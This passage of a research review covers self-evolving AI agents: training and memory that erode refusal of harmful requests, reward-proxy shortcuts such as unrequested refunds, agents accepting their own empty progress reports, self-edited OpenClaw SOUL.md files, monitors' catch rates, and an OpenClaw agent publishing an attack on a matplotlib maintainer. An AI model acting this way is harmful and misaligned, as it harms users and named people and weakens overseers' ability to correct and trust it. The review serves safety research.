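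|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, AZR | 22 | 24 | 23 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AZR | 23 | 15 | 17 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, AZR | 24 | 22 | 24 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, AZR | 30 | 27 | 28 | 29 |
| Qwen3 4B, R-Zero | 23 | 12 | 16 | 22 |
| Qwen3 8B, R-Zero | 25 | 14 | 18 | 30 |

Resistance fell in five of the six models during ordinary training. A verifier that checks whether code works has no reason to penalise this.

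ANCHOR adds a supervising model that reviews the tasks, plans, reasoning, outputs and test results. The supervisor is allowed to point out faults but not to supply corrections. A summary of its comments goes into the prompt for later steps. On these cases, ANCHOR did better than ordinary training for five models and equally well for the rest. Some mathematics and coding averages fell slightly, by up to 1.8 points.

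Shi and colleagues found that comments on the test results mattered most. Removing them reduced performance by an average of 14.3 per cent across five measures, compared with 1.7 per cent for comments on outputs. Reviewing 30 to 40 per cent of the material brought nearly all the benefit.

The supervisor is independent in that training does not change its weights, but it is another Qwen model, so it may miss the same problems as the models it supervises. It can request that a stage be repeated, but it cannot reject a weight update or restore an earlier version, and the reward still comes from the original system. Ordinary training raised the success rate of harmful requests against the 3B model from 15.6 to 24.1 per cent, and ANCHOR reduced it only to 22.5 per cent.

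GPT-5, from a different company, judged the 41 cases, and people checked its verdicts. In one published example, GPT-5 wrongly faulted a model for issuing a refund, when the action listed in the model's answer was to offer an alternative.

### SAHOO: distance from the first answer

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, monitor a model for drift while it repeatedly improves its answers. Qwen3-8B answers a question, and feedback on quality and broken rules goes into the prompt for the next attempt, for up to 20 cycles. A "Goal Drift Index" measures how far the latest answer has moved from the first:

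drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.12 × vocabulary + 0.21 × structure + 0.29 × distribution

Each component runs from 0 (no change) to 1. The last one compares the recent spread of answers with the original spread. For example, component values of 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 give an index of 0.33. The researchers chose the weights and a limit of 0.44 using human judgments of drift on a small set of tasks.

The second safeguard checks explicit rules, such as that code must be valid or that an answer must not invent facts. The third estimates the risk that the next answer will be clearly worse than the best so far:

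risk = Φ((best quality − δ − predicted quality)/σ)

Here δ is the smallest drop that counts, σ is the usual variation between cycles, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the best score is 0.80, the predicted score 0.78, δ 0.05 and σ 0.04, the risk is about 23 per cent. The process stops if drift or risk passes its limit, if an answer breaks every rule, or if quality stops changing.

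Over 189 tasks, average quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in coding and from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics, and the model broke no rules in either. On questions that test truthfulness, average quality rose only from 0.678 to 0.704, and the model broke rules 170 times, 91 of them by making something up. Average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.35.

Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same process without the safeguards, so the results do not show that the safeguards made a difference. The stopping rule partly explains the low average drift. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled within the limit, 27.5 per cent in one place and 91.5 per cent in another.

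Later cycles cannot alter the first answer, which serves as the reference, but it came from the model itself and may be wrong. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the starting behaviour is bad, the index measures distance from bad behaviour. Correcting a false answer therefore counts as drift. The index can also miss a serious change, because its formula gives an answer with an unrelated meaning 0.5 on the first component, which adds only 0.19 to the total. The rule checks and the benchmarks' correct answers are more independent, but they cover only what somebody has specified.

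### A loop that mistook analysis for progress

An agent's own verdicts can mislead it even if its weights never change. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* describes an agent that ran a consumer website for six weeks and accepted a cycle of work whenever the cycle produced a new analysis. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments were zero or flat. When the agent noticed the stagnation and wrote about it, that also counted as a new analysis.

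The operators then added a separate program that read the site's records and rejected cycles without real results or evidence of deployed work. In the next cycles, the agent shifted from analysis to releasing changes. This was a single case without a control, and the paper reports a change in the agent's behavior, not a rise in visitors.

The researchers therefore built a controlled test in which an agent edited a sign-up page. Simulated users responded to the page's size, the length of its text, the number of steps and whether it had a clear button. The page started with about 33 sign-ups. They ran each method three times, with six cycles per run.

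| What decides whether to keep a change | Accepted changes that did not help | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that reads the files and changes | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulated sign-ups | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The zero in the last row is true by definition, because the gate and the table use the same measurement. The second row is more informative. The stronger model was told to be critical and warned that decorative edits could backfire, yet it also rejected 37.5 per cent of the real improvements. In one cycle it approved a styled banner and a list of benefits, and sign-ups fell by 23. Its reasons were plausible, but nothing in the files showed how users would react.

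On a second task, the page had to meet five written requirements, such as containing an email field and having exactly three steps. The same judge made no mistakes because everything it needed was in the files. Relying on the agent's own report still meant accepting useless changes half the time. An outside measurement therefore matters most when success depends on information the judge cannot access.

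The benefit seems to come more from the gate than from the extra information. When the agent saw only whether each change had passed, not the number of sign-ups, the final average was 110.0 instead of 113.0. With three runs, that difference could be due to chance.

This reference is the most independent of the three. The simulator ran on a separate network, and before every run the researchers confirmed that the agent could not read a secret string stored there. The simulated users were still a proxy, since the researchers had chosen their preferences. In one cycle the agent removed the step that verified email addresses. The stronger model rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts, but sign-ups in the simulator rose by seven.

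## Agents that rewrite their memories, skills and character files

An agent's aims can shift even if nobody edits its scoring or retrains its model. Many language-model agents save notes about past tasks and reread them before new ones. The notes help the agent to work better, but they can also change what it works towards. The process has four steps:

1. The agent carries out a task and gets feedback, such as a customer's rating.
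2. It writes down a lesson, or saves the steps it took as a reusable skill.
3. When a similar task arrives, a search program copies the relevant notes or skills into the model's prompt.
4. The model acts on them, and the result provides material for further notes.

Suppose a customer-service agent grants a refund, gets the top rating, and notes that refunds lead to high ratings. It rereads this note whenever a customer complains, and may start offering refunds to customers who haven't asked for them. The rating was only a proxy for good service, and the agent now has a written tip for raising the rating. Such a note is based on one past success, which is little evidence of how it will affect other tasks.

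### Changes to memory, tools and workflow

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent fix ordinary software bugs for three rounds and summarise the strategies that had worked. They then asked it for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of these requests without the summaries and 54.4 per cent with them in its prompt. The share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The underlying model did not change. The comparison does not show whether the content of the summaries mattered, or whether any long text about solving coding problems would have had a similar effect.

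In a second experiment, the researchers wrote the memories themselves. Each of 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance contained records of past actions and feedback, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the agent's only response to a user with a gunshot wound was to offer reassurance and suggest deep breathing. Leading models of 2025 took harmful shortcuts in 71.8 per cent of the cases on average, but in none when they had no memories. Because the researchers built the cases to make a shortcut tempting, the figure does not show how often memory misleads agents in ordinary use.

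Safety can decline suddenly. In a simulated service job of 100 rounds, the agent's answers to ten test requests stayed about equally safe until round 60, when they became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Safety declined more gradually in models that trained on tasks they had set themselves.

Shao and colleagues also tested agents that write their own tools, using 25 pairs of tasks. For example, an agent might write a tool for unpacking archive files in the first task, then reuse it in the second on an archive designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Eight models acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of the second tasks on average, either because the tool was faulty or because the agent skipped a check when using it.

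A program rearranged a coding agent's workflow to raise the agent's score on programming problems. In the resulting workflow, the agent wrote three solutions and combined them into one answer. The share of harmful requests it refused fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, even though the change looks harmless. The combining step could favour the most detailed solution, which for a harmful request might be working malicious code instead of a harmless imitation.

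### Pairing each agent with one that cannot change

Language-model agents behave differently from run to run, so a safety failure after an agent has changed may not result from the change. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore paired each evolving agent with one that could not save anything.

The agents worked as personal assistants to a fictional user whose emails, calendar, finances and health records filled 89 files. Each of 48 task sequences had five tasks the evolving agent could learn from and five safety tests during which it could no longer change. Depending on the sequence, the agent could revise its operating instructions, its memory, or its tools and skills. For example, it might learn to prepare for a medical appointment by combining calendar, email and insurance records, but combining the same records when the user's employer asks could violate the user's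 privacy.

Across 720 safety tests with three models, the evolving agents completed 47.2 per cent of the tasks and the unchanging ones 35.7 per cent. The evolving agents also had 316 safety failures, while the unchanging ones had none.

That zero comes largely from how the researchers chose the tests. They started with tests that the unchanging agent had passed safely. A program then reworded each test up to five times, searching for a version that only the evolving agent failed. A fairer comparison counts every version tried, which gives 3,435 attempts by each kind of agent. The evolving agents failed 1,105 times (32.2 per cent) and the unchanging ones 833 times (24.3 per cent). Even this gap may be too wide, because the program was searching for tests that would produce a gap.

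A language model judged whether each failure came from something the agent had saved. Das and colleagues point out that attributing a failure to a particular note or tool would require comparing the agent with one that lacked only that item.

Failures were most common when the agent could change its tools and skills (55.8 per cent of tests), followed by its operating instructions (38.8 per cent) and its memory (37.1 per cent). One tool made the removal of private details optional when it should have been the default. A new rule in the operating instructions about what to do "always" often overrode the original safety rules.

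### Unsafe steps saved as skills

The learning tasks in SEABench contain no harmful requests. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when some tasks do. In their example, a user asks a coding agent for a script that sends private settings files to a team address, and tells it to save this as the standard set-up. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard scripts. The agent follows its saved skill and writes a script that sends the settings to an outside address.

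Each of the 25 test episodes had 21 tasks. Three blocks of malicious tasks alternated with three blocks of related ordinary tasks, and three more ordinary tasks followed in a new session. Between tasks, the researchers erased everything except the skill library. They tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for saving skills, all with the same language model.

All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. The worst combination caused harm in 30.7 per cent of the new session's tasks. When ordinary tasks replaced the malicious ones, the average rate of harm fell from 13.1 to 1.5 per cent, so the effect is closer to contamination by malicious tasks than to drift. In two combinations that the researchers studied further, just three malicious tasks raised the average rate of harm from 16.0 to 35.3 per cent, and six more raised it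 only to 41.3 per cent.

A skill that contains a harmful step can still be useful. In 12 of the 15 harmful combinations, the agent completed more of the new session's ordinary work than it did without saved skills. A gate that tested only for usefulness would have kept those skills.

### Models that depend on the wording of their skills

Some systems train the model while its skill library grows, so that each adapts to the other. After training, people or agents may keep editing the library while the model stays the same. In *Evolving Together, Failing Apart*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how well such models perform after these edits.

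Let J(θ, S) be the success rate of a model with weights θ and skill library S. In an idealised version of the training, each round keeps whichever candidate library gives the current model the highest J. If the last round's candidates include every rewrite S′ of the final library S*, then no rewrite can raise J, and the most it can lower J is

fragility = J(θ, S*) − min J(θ, S′)

This follows from choosing the maximum. Real training methods consider far fewer candidates, so Feng and colleagues tested the prediction on four such methods in six settings. A language model reworded the skills, left out steps or added irrelevant ones, or replaced their advice with bad advice. The table gives success rates as percentages.

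| Method and type of task | No skills | Original skills | Reworded | Incomplete | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRL, household tasks | 74.5 | 88.8 | 78.6 | 79.3 | 79.5 |
| SkillRL, online shopping | 45.9 | 52.4 | 51.5 | 47.4 | 51.7 |
| ReSkill, science experiments | 34.2 | 50.3 | 39.4 | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| ReSkill, household tasks | 63.3 | 76.9 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 65.4 |
| Evolving-RL, using websites | 15.8 | 25.2 | 23.2 | 20.3 | 20.4 |
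| ARISE, mathematics | 75.3 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 81.5 | 80.9 |

The most damaging rewrite in each setting removed 52 to 93 per cent of the gain from the skills. In three settings, rewording the skills did more damage than making their advice incomplete or misleading. Feng and colleagues conclude that the models had adapted to the phrasing of the skills as well as their meaning, although the rewriting model may also have dropped details that mattered. In five of the six settings, the models became more sensitive to at least one kind of rewrite as training went on.

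This makes a bad change harder to undo. Deleting an unsafe step from a skill is also a rewrite, so it may make a model that trained with the old version worse at its ordinary work. Feng and colleagues suggest training with many versions of the library, but they have not tested a remedy.

### How much the remedies restored

The first three rows of this table come from Shao and colleagues, and the last from Mao and colleagues.

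| Remedy | Measure | Before the agent changed | After | With the remedy | Damage undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder that memories are references, not rules | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| The same reminder | Harmful shortcuts taken | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Safety reminder for the step that combines solutions | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |
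| SafeEvolve, which checks skills at saving and retrieval | Harm in the new session | Near 0% | 21.3% | 4.0% | About 81% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the remedies, but a reminder has a weakness, since the same model has to weigh it against its memories. Reminders worked better for code from the internet, where the model had a specific question to answer. When Shao and colleagues told one model to refuse to package any project it found unsafe, it rejected 69.0 per cent of projects with hidden malicious code, up from 7.3 per cent. Extra safety training for a model that had trained itself raised its rate of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, which was still below its rate before it trained itself.

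SafeEvolve uses one model to mark unsafe passages in a new skill and another to delete or narrow them, without adding anything. It also counts the harmful outcomes that follow each skill's use and retires skills with too many. With SafeEvolve, agents completed only 40.7 per cent of the new session's ordinary tasks, down from 53.3 per cent. With SecureClaw, an existing rule-based security tool, they completed 60.0 per cent and caused harm in 4.7 per cent. Each percentage is based on 150 tasks, so SafeEvolve prevented one more harmful outcome than SecureClaw, but agents using it completed 29 fewer tasks. With a gentler version of SafeEvolve, agents completed 52.0 per cent and caused harm in 5.3 per cent.

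Mao and colleagues also ran SafeEvolve's controls with information about usefulness but not safety. Harm still fell to 8.0 per cent, and completion rose to 72.0 per cent. Much of the benefit may therefore come from pruning the library itself, rather than from the safety information.

Das and colleagues tested a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before the answer goes out. The monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about nine in ten harmful answers when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 54.8 per cent when it had changed its tools or skills. A faulty tool can do harm even when the agent's reasoning looks harmless.

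### OpenClaw and its SOUL.md file

OpenClaw is an open-source program for running a personal agent that can read messages, edit files and act online. According to *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), the agent's lasting state consists of skills, a memory file called MEMORY.md, and several files that define its identity and rules. One of these, SOUL.md, describes the agent's character and values, and OpenClaw adds it to the model's prompt in normal sessions.

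A new OpenClaw agent starts with a standard character file. The *SOUL.md template*, as it stood in November 2026, encourages the agent to have opinions and to respect its access to someone's life. It ends with the words "This file is yours to evolve" and an instruction to update the file as the agent learns who it is. Another line is an instruction to tell the user about any change, but the agent can edit that line too.

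The agent gets part of its idea of good conduct from SOUL.md, so an edit to the file can change the agent's standard as well as its behaviour, even though the file does not score anything.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

On 10 February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed the proposal because the project had reserved the task for human newcomers, according to Longterm Wiki. The agent replied with a link to a blog post, dated 11 February, that accused him of gatekeeping. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agent also accused him of prejudice. The agent later published an apology.

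Shambaugh investigated the agent's activity in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on The Shamblog. The agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the 1,100-word attack eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time, but not as proof that nobody had told it to retaliate.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously later that month. In the account that The Shamblog reproduces, the operator calls the project a social experiment in whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent managed its own schedule and had instructions to blog often. The operator mostly sent replies of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want". When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually told it to answer them without asking. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading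 it before publication. When the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it only to act more professionally. The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

### Who wrote the agent's character file?

The operator published the agent's SOUL.md but not its edit history, which Shambaugh had asked for. Comparing the file with OpenClaw's documents narrows down where some of the lines came from.

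| Line in the agent's file | Likely origin |
|---|---|
| "You're not a chatbot" | OpenClaw's template |
| "Your a scientific programming God!" | Probably a person, judging by the spelling |
| "Brevity is mandatory", "Call things out", "Swear when it lands" | Close to a ready-made prompt in OpenClaw's guide |
| "Don't stand down" | Unknown; the operator does not know when it appeared |
| "Champion Free Speech" | Unknown for the same reason, but a misspelt "amendment" suggests a person |
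| "This file is yours to evolve" | OpenClaw's template |

OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* contains a prompt that users can paste in to make the agent rewrite its own file with stronger opinions, more humour and some swearing. Several lines in the Rathbun file match this prompt almost word for word. Shambaugh had taken the AI-like style of many lines as evidence that the agent edited the file without being asked. If the prompt is older than the incident, the operator may have pasted it in, in which case the agent wrote those lines at a person's request. It is unclear when OpenClaw first published the prompt.

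The Rathbun file also lacks a safeguard found in OpenClaw's template of July 2026, which advised the agent to ask before acting externally when in doubt. The file's "only real rule" is not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else is "fair game". If the template already included the advice in February, either the operator or the agent removed it. The guide's prompt might have contributed, since it includes an instruction to delete every rule that sounds corporate.

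Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. In the first case, he thought it most likely that the operator had written some combative lines and the agent had added others. The operator is anonymous, and the published file may not be genuine.

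If the operator's account is true, the incident shows that an agent with little supervision can attack a named person without being told to. The character file contained no instruction to do harm and none of the usual tricks for bypassing a model's safety training. A single case cannot show how often this happens, because agents that accept a rejection quietly go unreported. It also does not establish that the agent's edits to its own file caused the attack. Testing that would require the file's history and repeated runs with the original version.

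### Measuring and limiting changes to these files

Researchers have since begun to measure how such files change. In *MicroVerse* (2026), 25 simulated agents live on a grid and need water to survive. Each has a fixed original profile and a current profile that it may rewrite. The program saves both at regular intervals, so researchers can compare any later profile with the original. In a pilot run, 27 of the 111 moral boundaries that agents added to their profiles concerned self-deception. *MicroVerse* cautions that a changed self-description does not prove that the agent acts differently.

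Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026), in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, score individual edits. Their program converts the old and new versions of a file into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. It then calculates

score = d · w + b

where d is the difference, scaled to a standard length, and w and b come from examples that people and a language model have labelled. The score estimates whether an edit makes the agent more or less inclined to seek out sensitive data. Adding up the scores of successive edits could reveal a series of small changes that each look harmless.

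The program got the direction right on 91.2 per cent of 68 edits to skill files, compared with 63.2 per cent for a set of pattern-matching rules. GPT-5.4 got all 68 right, but the program is faster and always gives the same edit the same score. The researchers wrote these edits to have a clear direction, and they did not test SOUL.md files.

OpenClaw's template has changed only slightly, and the agent may still edit the file. The November version replaces the July advice on external actions with an instruction to check before taking public actions that nobody asked for. Rathbun's operator had asked for frequent blog posts, so it is unclear whether the new instruction would have covered the attack.

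*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes a stronger protection. In its experiments, OpenClaw agents had no write access to their own SOUL.md, a restriction meant to prevent "personality drift". The paper cites Shambaugh for this drift, though he had considered it possible and had not established it. Even so, removing write access makes the file a fixed reference point, which a request to report changes cannot do.

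Locking one file may still not be enough to keep an agent's behaviour stable. An experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026) replaced an agent's self-description, which called for careful, cautious reasoning, with one that favoured quick, decisive answers. The agent then built up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Restoring the original description while keeping these memories did not restore the original behaviour. The test was small and preliminary, and used a language model as judge. Memories could similarly affect an OpenClaw agent that cannot edit SOUL.md, because it also has a MEMORY.md that stores what it has learned about its user's preferences.
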